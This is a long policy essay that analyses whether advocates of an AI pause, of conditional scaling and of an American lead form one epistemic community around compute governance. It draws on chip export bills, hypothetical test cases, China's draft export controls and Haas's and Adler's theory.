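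The charge was partly true. People worried about catastrophic risks from AI did help the campaign and provided much of its technical case. James Petrie, who helped design flexHEG and works at the Future of Life Institute, said that Nvidia's chips already contained the cryptographic key that location checks need. In 2023, the institute called for a pause on large AI experiments. Transformer, which reported Petrie's claim, disclosed that the institute donates to its publisher.

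But these people did not control the coalition. Banks and Cotton wanted to beat China, Warren wanted shorter queues for American businesses, and Microsoft and Amazon wanted chips. None of the four bills would limit the size of an American training run or require a safety test.

Of these laws, the GAIN AI Act is the weakest example of common ground. If Nvidia made a million chips in a year and the law moved 100,000 of them from Chinese buyers to American ones, the world would have as much compute as before, but American laboratories could train larger models. A supporter of a pause would gain very little from that and might well see it as a step backwards.

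Nvidia could reply that safety groups were hiding their real reasons. The groups' public arguments were well chosen for a Republican Congress. McGrail described the GAIN AI Act as "America First, for AI". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* discusses Chinese missiles, the surveillance of Uyghurs, Russian weapons and American competitiveness, but does not mention the danger of losing control of AI.

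Such documents cannot show how far the group was adapting its case to its audience, and it may have meant everything it said. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the associated Center for AI Safety, had argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* for tracking chips to keep them from terrorists and rogue states, which requires neither a pause nor a decisive American lead. Even if some supporters privately hoped for a pause, the bills they supported would not bring one about.

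## Cases in which the three aims need different designs

The chip bills before Congress deal with exports, so their supporters did not have to choose between a pause, safety conditions and an American lead. The five cases below would force that choice. Few people in any of the three camps have said publicly how they would decide these cases, so the answers are inferred from their reasons for controlling compute.

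### Tracking chips at home

Suppose Congress required every large American data centre to register its chips and confirm their location.

A supporter of a pause has to welcome the register, but would also want Beijing to be able to see and check its entries. Conditional scaling needs the register only for developers near a compute threshold, and gives no reason to show it to a foreign government.

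The aim of a national lead gives little reason to create a domestic register. A register might catch smugglers who buy chips inside the United States and ship them out, but it would also impose costs on American companies, and a leaked copy would help a rival plan espionage or sabotage. Supporters of a lead could tolerate a confidential register but not one open to China. All three camps might therefore accept a law to collect the information but disagree about who could read it.

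### Chips in exchange for inspection

Suppose China offered to open all its data centres to foreign inspectors if the United States sold it a million H200s.

Most supporters of a national lead would refuse to sell chips to Chinese companies even under inspection, because inspection shows what chips are doing but doesn't make them less powerful. Rhodium projects a sixfold American advantage in compute for 2027, and a sale that doubled the compute available to Chinese companies would cut it to threefold. People who want the lead mainly for safety have more reason to hesitate before refusing, because they worry that Chinese developers take too few precautions, and inspectors could check whether that was still true.

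Under conditional scaling, the offer is acceptable if inspectors can test the models and Chinese developers must stop when a model fails. The argument does not depend on the developer's nationality.

Inspection on this scale would be a major gain for supporters of a pause, but it would not by itself stop a training run. Supporters would have to insist that the deal also set a ceiling on training and restrict the new chips to running existing models, a use that MIRI's draft treaty allows.

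Under any version of the deal, China could expel the inspectors, and the United States could not recall the chips. A million H200s, running 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed, could complete 10^27 FLOP in about 12 days. Delivering the chips in small batches would reduce this danger. So would using chips that need a renewable licence to run, if the two governments could agree on who holds the keys. The current H200 export licences are already a weak form of this deal, since Chinese buyers must identify their users to get the chips.

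### A leading laboratory reaches a danger threshold

Suppose an American laboratory is nine months ahead of its nearest Chinese competitor, and tests show that its new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. How long should the laboratory stop?

Under conditional scaling, it stops for as long as the safeguards take to build. Someone who wants a lead for the sake of safety would accept a delay only while the lead lasts:

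delay = the smaller of *s* and (*L* − *m*)

Here *s* is the time the safeguards need, *L* is the present lead, and *m* is the smallest lead that a supporter of the national-lead strategy would accept. Suppose *m* is three months. If the safeguards take four months, both strategies require a four-month stop. If they take 14 months, conditional scaling requires a 14-month stop, even though the Chinese laboratory would draw level after nine. The supporter of a national lead would resume after six months, when the lead had fallen to three.

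The formula also depends on knowing the lead, which is hard to measure and which the laboratory has a reason to understate. If the laboratory reported a lead of six months instead of nine, the longest permitted delay would fall from six months to three. Anthropic's promise to delay has the same weakness because it depends partly on its lead.

People who want a national lead for the sake of power would delay as little as possible. They might keep the model from the public but let the government use it. Supporters of a pause would say that the training run should never have happened and that the laboratory should not build anything stronger until an international agreement allows it.

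### A rival halts and asks for relief

Suppose inspectors confirm that China has stopped training more capable models, and Beijing asks Washington to lift its chip controls. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Deakin University researcher Muhammad Amir gives reasons to doubt that this would happen. He asks whether Beijing would pause while American companies were ahead, and whether Washington would accept a freeze it could not confirm.

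If it did happen, supporters of a pause would first want American laboratories to stop too. They would also have to offer China some relief, because a country that gains nothing by halting has little reason to keep doing so. Inspectors verifying the halt can easily count American chips delivered to declared sites, but chipmaking machines would let China produce its own chips, which are harder to count. Supporters of a pause might therefore favor allowing exports of chips but not of the machines.

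Supporters of a national lead would want to withhold both, because China could restart its training runs at short notice and the controls would limit the size of those runs. But some of them also defend the controls as bargaining power, and Washington cannot use the controls to obtain a verified halt if it would not relax them in return.

Supporters of conditional scaling have reason to restore access for any developer that accepts equivalent tests and safeguards, even one that never stopped training, and to refuse it to a developer that has stopped but will not accept them. Their decision does not depend on whether China has halted.

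### Training becomes cheaper

If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, any fixed compute threshold will soon miss models it was meant to cover.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that efficiency gains and smuggling have already undermined chips as a permanent chokepoint. It proposes that governments combine compute thresholds with checks on cloud customers and restrictions on who may run advanced models, for what purposes and at what scale. This suits conditional scaling well, because regulators can still control how people use a model when its training compute no longer reveals much about it. It does not satisfy supporters of a pause, who think controls on use come too late once a dangerous model exists. They would have to lower the ceiling on training compute, look for smaller clusters and restrict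 research that reduces the compute needed for training.

More efficient training methods are less of a problem for a national lead if both countries benefit equally. In two years, a Chinese customer just below the November 2026 limit on remote access could need only about 17 days to train a model that now takes about five months. The rule would then fail to keep a particular ability out of Chinese hands, but it could still keep China behind, because American companies would be using the same methods on far more chips.

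Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute, but points out that DeepSeek still released a strong and much cheaper model. Amodei drew the opposite lesson from DeepSeek.

### Where the answers meet

| Case | Pause | Conditional scaling | National lead | Do all three agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking extends to domestic chips | Yes, with access for rivals | Yes, above a threshold | Little need; confidential at most | **No** |
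| Rival offers inspection for chips | Accept with a ceiling on training | Accept if inspectors can test models and failures lead to a stop | Refuse, or trade very little | **In part:** any delivery should come in stages |
| Leading laboratory crosses a threshold | Stop until an international agreement allows more | Stop until safeguards are ready | Stop briefly, if at all | **In part:** protect the model from theft |
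| Rival halts and asks for relief | Halt too, and send chips to inspected sites | Relief for developers that meet the conditions | Keep the controls | **In part:** keep counting the rival's chips |
| Cheaper training makes the threshold obsolete | Lower the ceiling and restrict research | Rely more on tests and control of use | Preserve the gap in compute | **In part:** review the number regularly |

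The three camps disagree on the main decision in each of these cases, and where they partly agree, they do so for different reasons. All three want to protect a dangerous model from theft, for example, but supporters of a national lead worry mainly about Chinese spies, while supporters of a pause would worry about any further copy. The camps can also agree to review a threshold without agreeing on whether to raise or lower it.

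### Whether denial creates leverage or destroys trust

People who want a pause disagree about whether export controls make one more likely. Those who support the controls reason as follows:

1. A government will agree to stop only if it prefers stopping to racing.
2. If China had as much compute as the United States, it would have a good chance of winning and little reason to stop.
3. Controls reduce that chance and make an agreement more attractive.
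4. The United States should therefore give up its advantage as part of an agreement, as countries do with weapons in an arms treaty, and not beforehand.

Supporters of the export controls also argue that most of the damage to US diplomatic relations happened in 2022, when the controls began, so lifting them now would give up the advantage without removing the resentment. The controls also lead governments and companies to develop chip registers and location checks, which a treaty could use.

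Critics answer that an agreement needs trust as well as leverage, and that trust is much scarcer. Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration imposed controls to obtain a pause, so Beijing has no reason to see the controls as an invitation to one. Critics also compare AI chips to oil or steel, which the whole economy needs even though they have military uses. Refusing to sell chips therefore seems more hostile than refusing to sell fighter jets. These critics think lifting the controls would restore some trust, though not all of it.

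A simple calculation shows how the two arguments fit together. Let *p* be China's chance of winning a race and *q* its estimate of the chance that the United States would honour a treaty. Suppose China values winning at 2, a treaty that both sides keep at 1, and either losing or being cheated at 0. It prefers the treaty when:

*q* > 2*p*

In this model, China signs if its trust, *q*, is more than twice its chance of winning, *p*. Suppose, using invented numbers, that *p* is 0.4 and *q* is 0.85 without controls. China signs, because 0.85 is more than 0.8. If controls halve *p* to 0.2 but also reduce *q* to 0.35, China refuses, because 0.35 is less than 0.4. If they reduce *q* only to 0.6, China signs more readily than it would without controls. Controls therefore help only if they reduce China's chance of winning by a larger proportion than they reduce its trust.

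### Chinese responses to the controls

Chinese officials have condemned the controls in general terms. In July 2026, according to Chow, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington told the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology. In October the commerce ministry said it firmly opposed American sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). These statements are weak evidence about what Beijing would accept in private, because a government hoping to bargain for relief would also complain in public.

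Yao Xu and Li Chenyao make more specific objections in Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). They examine a draft American rule, which the government withdrew in March 2026, that would have applied worldwide and based licensing on the number of chips a company wanted. From press reports, they expected that a company buying more than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have to get prior approval and disclose its customers. American officials might then have entered foreign data centres to examine the servers and read operating logs. Yao and Li call the disclosure a "largely one-way transparency requirement" and say it would make foreign data centres look increasingly like an American "enclave".

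Treaty inspectors would also enter buildings and read logs. Mutual inspections would address the complaint about one-way transparency, but not the objection that foreign inspectors threaten a country's sovereignty. The domestic register in the first test case would help negotiators because Washington could offer to open its own records.

Yao and Li also argue that a complete cut-off could speed up the development of foreign substitutes, whereas limited sales of weaker chips could keep competitors permanently behind. If Beijing reads American policy this way, it will see relaxed controls, like those on the H200, as another form of containment. Easing the controls would then be less likely to restore trust than critics hope.

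Their concern about substitutes supports the critics' other main argument, that denial moves chip production out of view. Amir notes that within a year of tighter American controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone. Making phone chips does not prove that a company can make AI chips in large numbers, and Huawei is still far behind Nvidia by Anthropic's figures.

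A small Chinese chip industry is much more reassuring to supporters of a national lead than to supporters of a pause. One per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips is about 200,000. If those chips were as fast as H100s, that would be six times the number inspectors could safely miss under a cap of 10^27 FLOP. Chinese factories could therefore make enough chips to break a treaty even if they made too few to win a race. A treaty could put inspectors in the factories, but the inspectors would still have to work out how many chips had been made before inspections began.

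### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls of its own. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to a catalogue of banned or restricted exports. As Chan (2026) reports in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents for national defence. It could also restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading abilities.

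The draft also covers technology for computing clusters and would restrict exports of design technology for some advanced AI chips. It exempts published research and technology already released as open source. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Public consultation closed on 15 November.

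The commerce ministry said the controls would help ensure "that AI remains under human control" and prevent misuse, including by systems that write malicious software on their own. These aims sound close to conditional scaling, but the draft regulates exports, so it would not stop a Chinese laboratory from training a dangerous model for use at home. American chip controls likewise do not restrict domestic training.

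The size limit is also a poor guide to training compute. A model with 2 trillion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would take 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP to train if it used all its parameters for each token. If it used only 50 billion for each token, it would take 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the European threshold. Its parameter count under the Chinese draft would be the same in both cases.

Officials and scholars disagree about how far the draft is a response to American policy. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson who called it routine and said it did not target any country. It also quotes Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics, who said that certain countries were restricting China's research and that the catalogue would help stop others from "cherry-picking"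 its advanced technology. An analyst quoted by Chan saw the draft as a response to Western demands for technological sovereignty. American controls are probably only part of the explanation, because the popularity of Chinese models abroad has also given China new reasons to control exports.

China's control of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, is a more important precedent for people who hope to use denial as leverage. China restricted rare earth exports in 2025 in response to American tariffs. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that by September 2026 the White House was still negotiating to restore supplies. A country that can retaliate with its own embargo is harder to push into a treaty.

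### What the record says about the dispute

The chip controls have not prevented all cooperation. At their September 2026 summit in Washington, with the controls still in force, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. But Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes the talks as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, which requires far less trust than a halt. Amir thinks crisis channels are achievable because each government benefits from avoiding an accidental war whatever the other does.

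Relaxing the controls has produced little evidence for the critics' case. When Washington allowed H20 sales to resume in 2025, the Chinese regulator asked Nvidia about back doors. When it allowed H200 sales, Beijing kept most of the chips out. These were poor tests of goodwill, because Washington had stopped and restarted sales within months and wanted a 25% tariff on the H200. But Beijing's refusal also weakens the case for using chip sales as leverage, since the United States gains little by offering chips that China does not want to depend on.

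Nobody has tested the central claim that export controls give the United States leverage to secure a pause, because no American government has offered to lift them in return for a verified halt. Supporters of a pause who want to use the controls this way need published conditions for relief and equivalent limits on American laboratories. MIRI's treaty would impose those limits but give up the American lead. Amodei wants safety talks with China but would keep the controls. Until Washington makes such an offer, the controls help a pause mainly by leading to the development of tracking tools. They also give China more reason to distrust those tools and to make its own chips.

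### An export control used against an American company

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make an American company, Anthropic, withdraw two models it had just released, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June the department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use the models in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones at scale, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to S&P Global (2026).

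The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It argued that the method had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the government had based the decision on its own assessment of the risks of letting the model spread.

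The legal basis was unusual. The department cited a rule on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, then applied it to all foreign nationals. It also treated use of a model as an export. Under American law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a stretch to apply this rule to a chatbot, because users see its answers but never its weights or code. The department could reply that a rival might train a copy of the model on enough of its answers. The essay's answer is that the rules already exempt finished software, which skilled engineers can also reverse-engineer.

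Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain* describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". China's October draft would not restrict this kind of access, so the American order went further on this point.

On 26 June the department let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organisations. Four days later it dropped the licence requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then the episode had also affected OpenAI, which limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request and received approval for a wider launch in July. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier*, points out that an executive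 order issued ten days before the letter had disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

The administration had thus stopped an American release on safety grounds with an instrument meant for denying technology to foreign rivals. Conditional scaling calls for something similar, but with a published threshold, a known test and stated conditions for resuming. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result an arbitrary form of licensing and suggests that the administration was mainly pursuing its feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. The published evidence is not enough to establish the administration's motive.

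The order did even less for a pause, because it restricted access to finished models and did not forbid Anthropic from training new ones. Supporters of a national lead had reason to object too. Stratfor warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers win foreign customers. Foreign governments also learned that Washington could cut off their access to an American model within hours, which gives them a reason to want models of their own.

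The administration completed a framework for future releases in August but did not publish it. In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, American companies could not give other countries' safety institutes the access that a treaty based on joint testing would require.

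## What a common policy enterprise is

Supporters of a pause, of conditional scaling and of a national lead back many of the same instruments, but they would use them for different ends. Political scientists call experts who agree closely enough to act together on policy an epistemic community. The standard definition comes from Haas's *Introduction* (1992) to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an "authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge" within it. They may come from different disciplines, but they must share:

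1. principled beliefs, the values that give them a reason to act
2. causal beliefs about what produces a problem, and therefore about which policies would lead to which results
3. notions of validity, their own standards for judging what counts as knowledge
4. a common policy enterprise, "a set of common practices associated with a set of problems" to which they apply their expertise, presumably because they think people will be better off

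The scientists who worked to protect the ozone layer are an example. They valued a safe environment, believed that certain industrial chemicals were destroying ozone, accepted the same kinds of measurements as evidence, and worked to get the chemicals controlled.

### What the concept was meant to explain

Haas asked what happens when governments don't know what they want. Many theories of international relations assume that they do know, and that they then bargain or fight over it. Ministers could not see the ozone layer, for example, and could not work out for themselves whether a ban on chemicals would help or hurt their country.

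In such cases, often after a crisis, governments turn to specialists, who explain causes and likely effects, point out links with other problems, help governments identify their interests, and draft policies. Some of these specialists take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their views become routine. If the same community advises several governments, those governments may adopt similar policies even when no powerful state forces them to.

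This explanation works only if the advisers in different capitals give roughly the same advice, which is why their shared beliefs matter. The advice does not have to be right. Haas was studying the political influence of experts, and he treated knowledge as accepted belief, whether or not it was correct. A researcher can therefore ask whether a group is an epistemic community without first deciding whether its theory is true.

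### Other groups that influence policy

Haas compares epistemic communities with other groups in a figure made up of two grids. Combined, they look like this:

| Group | Principled beliefs | Causal beliefs | Knowledge base | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic communities | Shared | Shared | Agreed | Shared |
| Interest groups and social movements | Shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | Shared |
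| Disciplines and professions | Not shared | Shared | Agreed | Not shared |
| Bureaucratic coalitions | Not shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | Shared |
| Legislators and bureaucratic agencies | Not shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | Not shared |

Members of an interest group may want the same law for the same moral reasons without sharing a theory of the problem. Members of a profession share a body of knowledge but can disagree about what to do with it. Economists as a whole are a profession, for example, while Keynesian economists might form an epistemic community because they work on particular projects that follow from their views. Government agencies mostly try to protect their missions and budgets.

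Bureaucratic coalitions are the most instructive case because theirs is the only row in the table where the entries for interests and principled beliefs differ. Two ministries might both want a dam, one for electricity and the other for irrigation, without sharing the same values or agreeing on what the dam is for.

### Common practices or common interests

Haas describes the fourth criterion, a common policy enterprise, in two ways. He defines it as a set of common practices directed at a set of problems, but beside the figure he writes "a common policy enterprise (common interests)". People can have common practices without common interests, or the reverse.

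Suppose three fisheries scientists all advise a government to put a satellite tracker on every fishing boat. One wants to close the fishery until the fish recover. Another wants boats to stop only when the catch reaches a set level. The third wants to keep foreign boats out. They survey the same waters, use the same methods and testify to the same parliamentary committee.

The scientists have a common policy enterprise if judged by their practices, since they apply the same skills to the same problem and each thinks the result will benefit people. Judged by their interests, they have one only if "interests" means getting the tracker law passed, which they all want. They disagree about what should happen to the fishery. Once the trackers were working, one scientist would send every boat back to port, while another would send back only the foreign ones. The weaker meaning, where wanting the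 same law is enough, fits Haas's figure, in which bureaucratic coalitions have common interests without common values.

People can also have a common interest without common practices. A marine biologist and the owner of a seaside hotel may both want whaling to stop nearby, but the hotel owner does no research.

Haas's closing pages support the definition based on practices. He writes there that any knowledge-based group may share standards of validity and a policy enterprise, and that members of an epistemic community also share principled and causal beliefs. His examples of knowledge-based groups include professions, which according to the figure do not have common interests. Both statements can be true if an enterprise consists of practices. Doctors, for instance, all treat disease but need not want the same health policy. On this view the fourth criterion is fairly easy to meet, and a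 group that meets it may still fail the others.

Other passages suggest a stricter test. In a footnote, Haas lists phrases that came up while he and his colleagues were preparing the special issue, including one about a "policy project" that draws on shared values and shared causal beliefs. By that standard, the three fisheries scientists have no common project, because they want the trackers for different reasons. Haas left the phrase out of his formal definition, but Emanuel Adler's article in the same issue gives the fourth criterion as "a common policy project".

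Haas also thinks that "shared aversions" hold a community together. Its members are reluctant to work on policies outside their common enterprise, or to defend a policy with an explanation they do not accept. The scientist who wants catch limits would hesitate to sign a statement presenting trackers as a way to keep foreigners out, even if the statement would help pass the law.

Later scholars have not settled the matter. Dunlop's (2011) handbook chapter, *Epistemic Communities*, treats causal beliefs and standards of validity as the distinctive features of Haas's communities, but notes that Haas does not weigh the different kinds of belief against one another. Of the 638 works she found that cited his introduction, few used all four criteria to identify a community. Most used "epistemic community" loosely for any group of experts who give policy advice.

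### When members should withdraw

Haas suggests a test for telling an epistemic community from an interest group. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs. In an earlier version of the test, which Dunlop quotes, they would "retract their advice or suspend judgement".

He illustrates the contrast with M. J. Peterson's study of whaling, which separates cetologists (scientists who study whales) from the managers of the whaling industry and from environmental campaigners. Suppose new counts showed that a whale species had fully recovered. A cetologist who had opposed hunting for fear of extinction would have to reconsider, but a campaigner who thinks killing whales is wrong would not. The industry wanted to hunt them anyway.

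The test also shows whether people support a measure for the same reason. If researchers found that a disease was killing the fish and that fishing made no difference, two of the three fisheries scientists would lose their main argument for trackers, but the one who wants to exclude foreign boats would still ask for them. The group would split, whereas the members of an epistemic community should all withdraw their support.

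Haas gives little direct evidence that communities behave this way. He mentions atmospheric scientists who kept to their scientific beliefs although these conflicted with their employer's immediate economic needs, and C. Everett Koop, an American surgeon general who personally opposed abortion but resisted political pressure to oppose it on medical grounds. These experts resisted pressure, but neither case shows them giving up a policy because of new evidence. A closer example is the attempt to coordinate international trade in commodities, which collapsed after new research led to agreement that cooperation would not benefit both sides. But the failure of that negotiation does not show what the experts would have done if governments had wanted to continue.

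The test is also hard to apply in advance. A researcher has to wait for contrary evidence or guess how people would react to it, and experts can always dispute whether the evidence contradicts them. If nobody can test a theory, contrary evidence may never appear. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, recalls Adler's point that the knowledge behind nuclear arms control was partly "imaginary", because its scenarios of nuclear war were hypothetical. Policymakers treated the theory as proven anyway.

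### Arms control and its factions

*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler 1992) studies the American specialists who developed the idea of nuclear arms control. They thought two hostile powers could make war less likely by agreeing to limit some of their weapons, even if they kept the rest.

They came to this idea in different ways. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who advised the president, had been staff director of a study on protecting the United States from nuclear attack. The study convinced him that defences could not prevent enormous loss of life as long as the Soviet Union tried to match the American military effort. The economist Thomas Schelling worked from theories of bargaining. Many of the physicists who advised the government had worked in wartime weapons laboratories.

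The American government chose the specialists' ideas as the basis for its negotiations with the Soviet Union, where the ideas also spread. The negotiations produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against missiles. Part of the reasoning was that if one side could shield itself, the other would build more missiles to get through.

Adler concluded that the arms control community was a collection of factions with common ground against their rivals. Those rivals included strategists who believed a country could fight and win a nuclear war, an idea William Borden had set out in a 1946 book. The arms controllers' influence suggests that a community can succeed without agreeing on everything.

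A footnote in Adler's article describes a more difficult case, in which some scientists who generally wanted disarmament, which went much further than arms control, agreed to support arms control as a temporary measure. The peace movement also helped make room for arms control. The campaign group Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) sometimes helped the arms controllers, although it had a very different vision of peace.

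This is the closest precedent for people who agree on an instrument but disagree about its purpose. Adler describes the groups that wanted nuclear abolition or total disarmament as separate communities. The footnote says that the scientists supported arms control, but not that they joined the arms control community. His article is therefore good evidence that several factions can make up one community and that people with more radical aims can help it, but weaker evidence that those people become members.

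A common policy enterprise is also temporary. A treaty that limits missile defences suits both people who expect to live with nuclear weapons indefinitely and people who hope to abolish them later. Both groups can support the treaty until somebody proposes abolition, and then they have to take different sides.

### Allies in the Mediterranean

Haas used a narrower definition in his own research. *Do regimes matter?* (Haas, 1989) examines the Mediterranean Action Plan, a coordinated effort to protect the sea from pollution. Haas found that the plan empowered a group of experts, who then persuaded their governments to pursue new objectives. These experts worked as a coalition across borders and helped bring national policies closer together.

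Several other groups of natural scientists supported the same effort, but Haas did not count them as members of what he calls the ecological epistemic community. He explains in a footnote to his 1992 introduction that they were allied with the community and shared some of its causal beliefs and policy concerns, but not its "full array of normative and causal beliefs". He describes such alliances as common and short-term.

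By this standard, scientists who want disarmament but support arms control for now are allies of the arms control community. It is less clear how Haas's standard would apply to the factions that Adler placed inside that community. Haas and Adler use almost the same definition, so they differ mainly in how closely they expect members to agree.

Whether people count as one community depends partly on how broadly one describes their beliefs. Almost everyone involved in the nuclear debate wanted to prevent a nuclear war. Fewer people thought that missile defences made one more likely, and fewer still agreed on how many missiles each country should keep. The more detail a researcher includes when describing beliefs, the more communities they will find, from one large community to a separate one for every research group.

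Where experts use mathematical models, Haas suggests checking whether the models contain the same key variables and equations. Early publications, speeches, interviews and testimony to legislatures can reveal other beliefs. This should work well for atmospheric scientists, but it works less well when people disagree about values or about how far to trust a foreign government, because their models may not include either.

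Another way to choose the level of detail is to ask whether a disagreement would change the experts' advice on a decision the policy will soon require, though neither author proposes this. Arms controllers who differed over the ideal number of missiles could still give the same advice on missile defences. But the three fisheries scientists would give different advice once the trackers were working and the government asked which boats could go to sea.

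James Sebenius, whose argument Dunlop summarises, thought that an epistemic community might have to bargain with outsiders to turn its "natural coalition" of believers into a "winning coalition". These allies may be essential to passing a law, but unlike members, they support it because it suits their own purposes. They have no reason to keep supporting it if those purposes change or the law begins to work against them.

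### Cohesion and common goals

Haas's definition seems to require a yes or no answer. Cross argues that epistemic communities range from weak to strong, and that those with more internal cohesion probably have more influence. This is a hypothesis for other researchers to test. She suggests measuring cohesion by:

- how members are selected and trained
- how often they meet, and how well those meetings work
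- the professional norms they have in common
- their common culture, including a sense of purpose and identity

A community need not be strong on every measure. Cross expects close professional ties to help members overcome an initial disagreement about policy. In one of her examples, member states instruct their ambassadors to the European Union to defend national positions, but the ambassadors often try to persuade their governments of the benefits of acting together. Senior military officers in the EU sometimes skip a meeting if their instructions would break an existing consensus, and send deputies to read the instructions out.

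The factions Adler describes had opportunities to form similar ties. His notes recount how scientists became advisers through the wartime laboratories and later through military "summer studies". If Cross is right, this shared experience may have helped them act together despite their differences.

But close colleagues can want different things. None of Cross's measures records which policy each member supports, although her idea of a common culture includes a sense of purpose. She treats agreement on goals as a separate requirement. Members must interpret information in similar ways and "form the same goals about what should be done". So she does not count political scientists at a large annual conference as an epistemic community, even though they have similar training and meet regularly.

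Technical training does not guarantee shared goals either. Dunlop cites Mitchell and colleagues, who surveyed nuclear scientists in the United States and the European Union and found that their policy preferences depended partly on their country and on whether they leaned left or right politically. Cross expects experts in one field who pursue different goals to form several communities, which may compete. Jeremy Youde found this in South Africa, where one group of experts rejected the usual explanation of AIDS and recommended radically different policies.

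Cross's strongest examples of cohesion also come from unusual settings. EU ambassadors and military officers work in small committees, meet often and have to produce a common position. Researchers who belong to different campaigns, companies and governments face much less pressure to do so. They can support the same instrument for years without having to agree on what it is for.

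## Whether agreement on an instrument is enough

Supporters of a pause, of conditional scaling and of a national lead can all use a register of advanced chips, but for different purposes. There is a good case that some of them still share a policy project, though far fewer than the total in the three camps.

### The argument for a common enterprise

Four claims support it:

1. People in all three camps use the same practices. They count chips, convert them into FLOP, time signals and design inspections.
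2. They apply these practices to the same problem, which is that very capable AI could cause a catastrophe.
3. They share the causal belief that compute largely determines what the strongest AI can do, and that governments can control it.
4. They work together on papers, in campaigns and before Congress.

The three camps do share practices. A treaty inspector, the European Commission and the US Commerce Department would all get the same answer from the formula that converts chips and days into FLOP. If an enterprise is a set of practices, this is most of what the fourth criterion requires. But Haas meant practices to which experts apply their professional skill, and most people in the three camps are not experts on compute. Senator Cotton, for example, wrote a chip-tracking bill but does not design location checks. Therefore, at most the specialists who advise the camps can form an epistemic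 community, not the camps as a whole.

The claim that the three camps share a problem holds only if the problem is described broadly. One camp fears superintelligence in anyone's hands, another fears a model whose capabilities outpace its safeguards, and the third fears a rival country getting there first. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found a related division between those who regard AI as a controllable tool and those who regard it as an uncontrollable agent. The first group has reason to ask who controls AI, and the second whether anyone can. Yet 78% of the sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so experts can share this concern even when they understand the danger differently.

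The three camps agree that more compute generally produces more capable AI. But causal beliefs, as Haas uses the term, also cover the likely results of policies. The camps disagree about whether safety work can keep up, whether a rival would honour a treaty, and whether withholding chips produces a lasting lead or a Chinese chip industry, and what each would do with a register depends on those beliefs.

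The camps' joint work on compute governance fits the arms control precedent better than the Mediterranean one. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler counted several factions as one community because they had common ground against their rivals, and the compute camps have had a common opponent, Nvidia. But the arms controllers also shared a theory that two hostile powers would both be safer if both accepted limits. Supporters of a national lead do not think the United States would be safer if it accepted the limits it wants for China. Haas's Mediterranean study sets a stricter standard, under which the camps are allies rather than one community.

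### The argument against

The opposing argument is that the three camps want incompatible outcomes, need compute governance to be designed differently, and would each stop supporting it once it no longer served their purpose.

If an enterprise consists of practices, incompatible outcomes do not matter to the fourth criterion, but they may count against the requirement of shared values. For Adler, these include "consummatory values", meaning ends that people want for their own sake. Some of the camps are closer in their values than their policies suggest. Supporters of a pause and of conditional scaling both want to avoid a catastrophe and would let safe AI go ahead. They disagree mainly about facts, such as how hard safety is and how early the danger begins. Someone who wants an American lead to buy time for safety could share their values too.

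Someone who wants a national lead for the sake of power has a different goal. In *AI and the American Dream*, a statement to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) stressed that export controls are important to preserving America's "technological, economic, and national-security advantages". A verified halt by both countries would not preserve a growing advantage, however safe it made the world. The deepest division is therefore within the national-lead camp, between people who want the lead for safety and people who want it for power.

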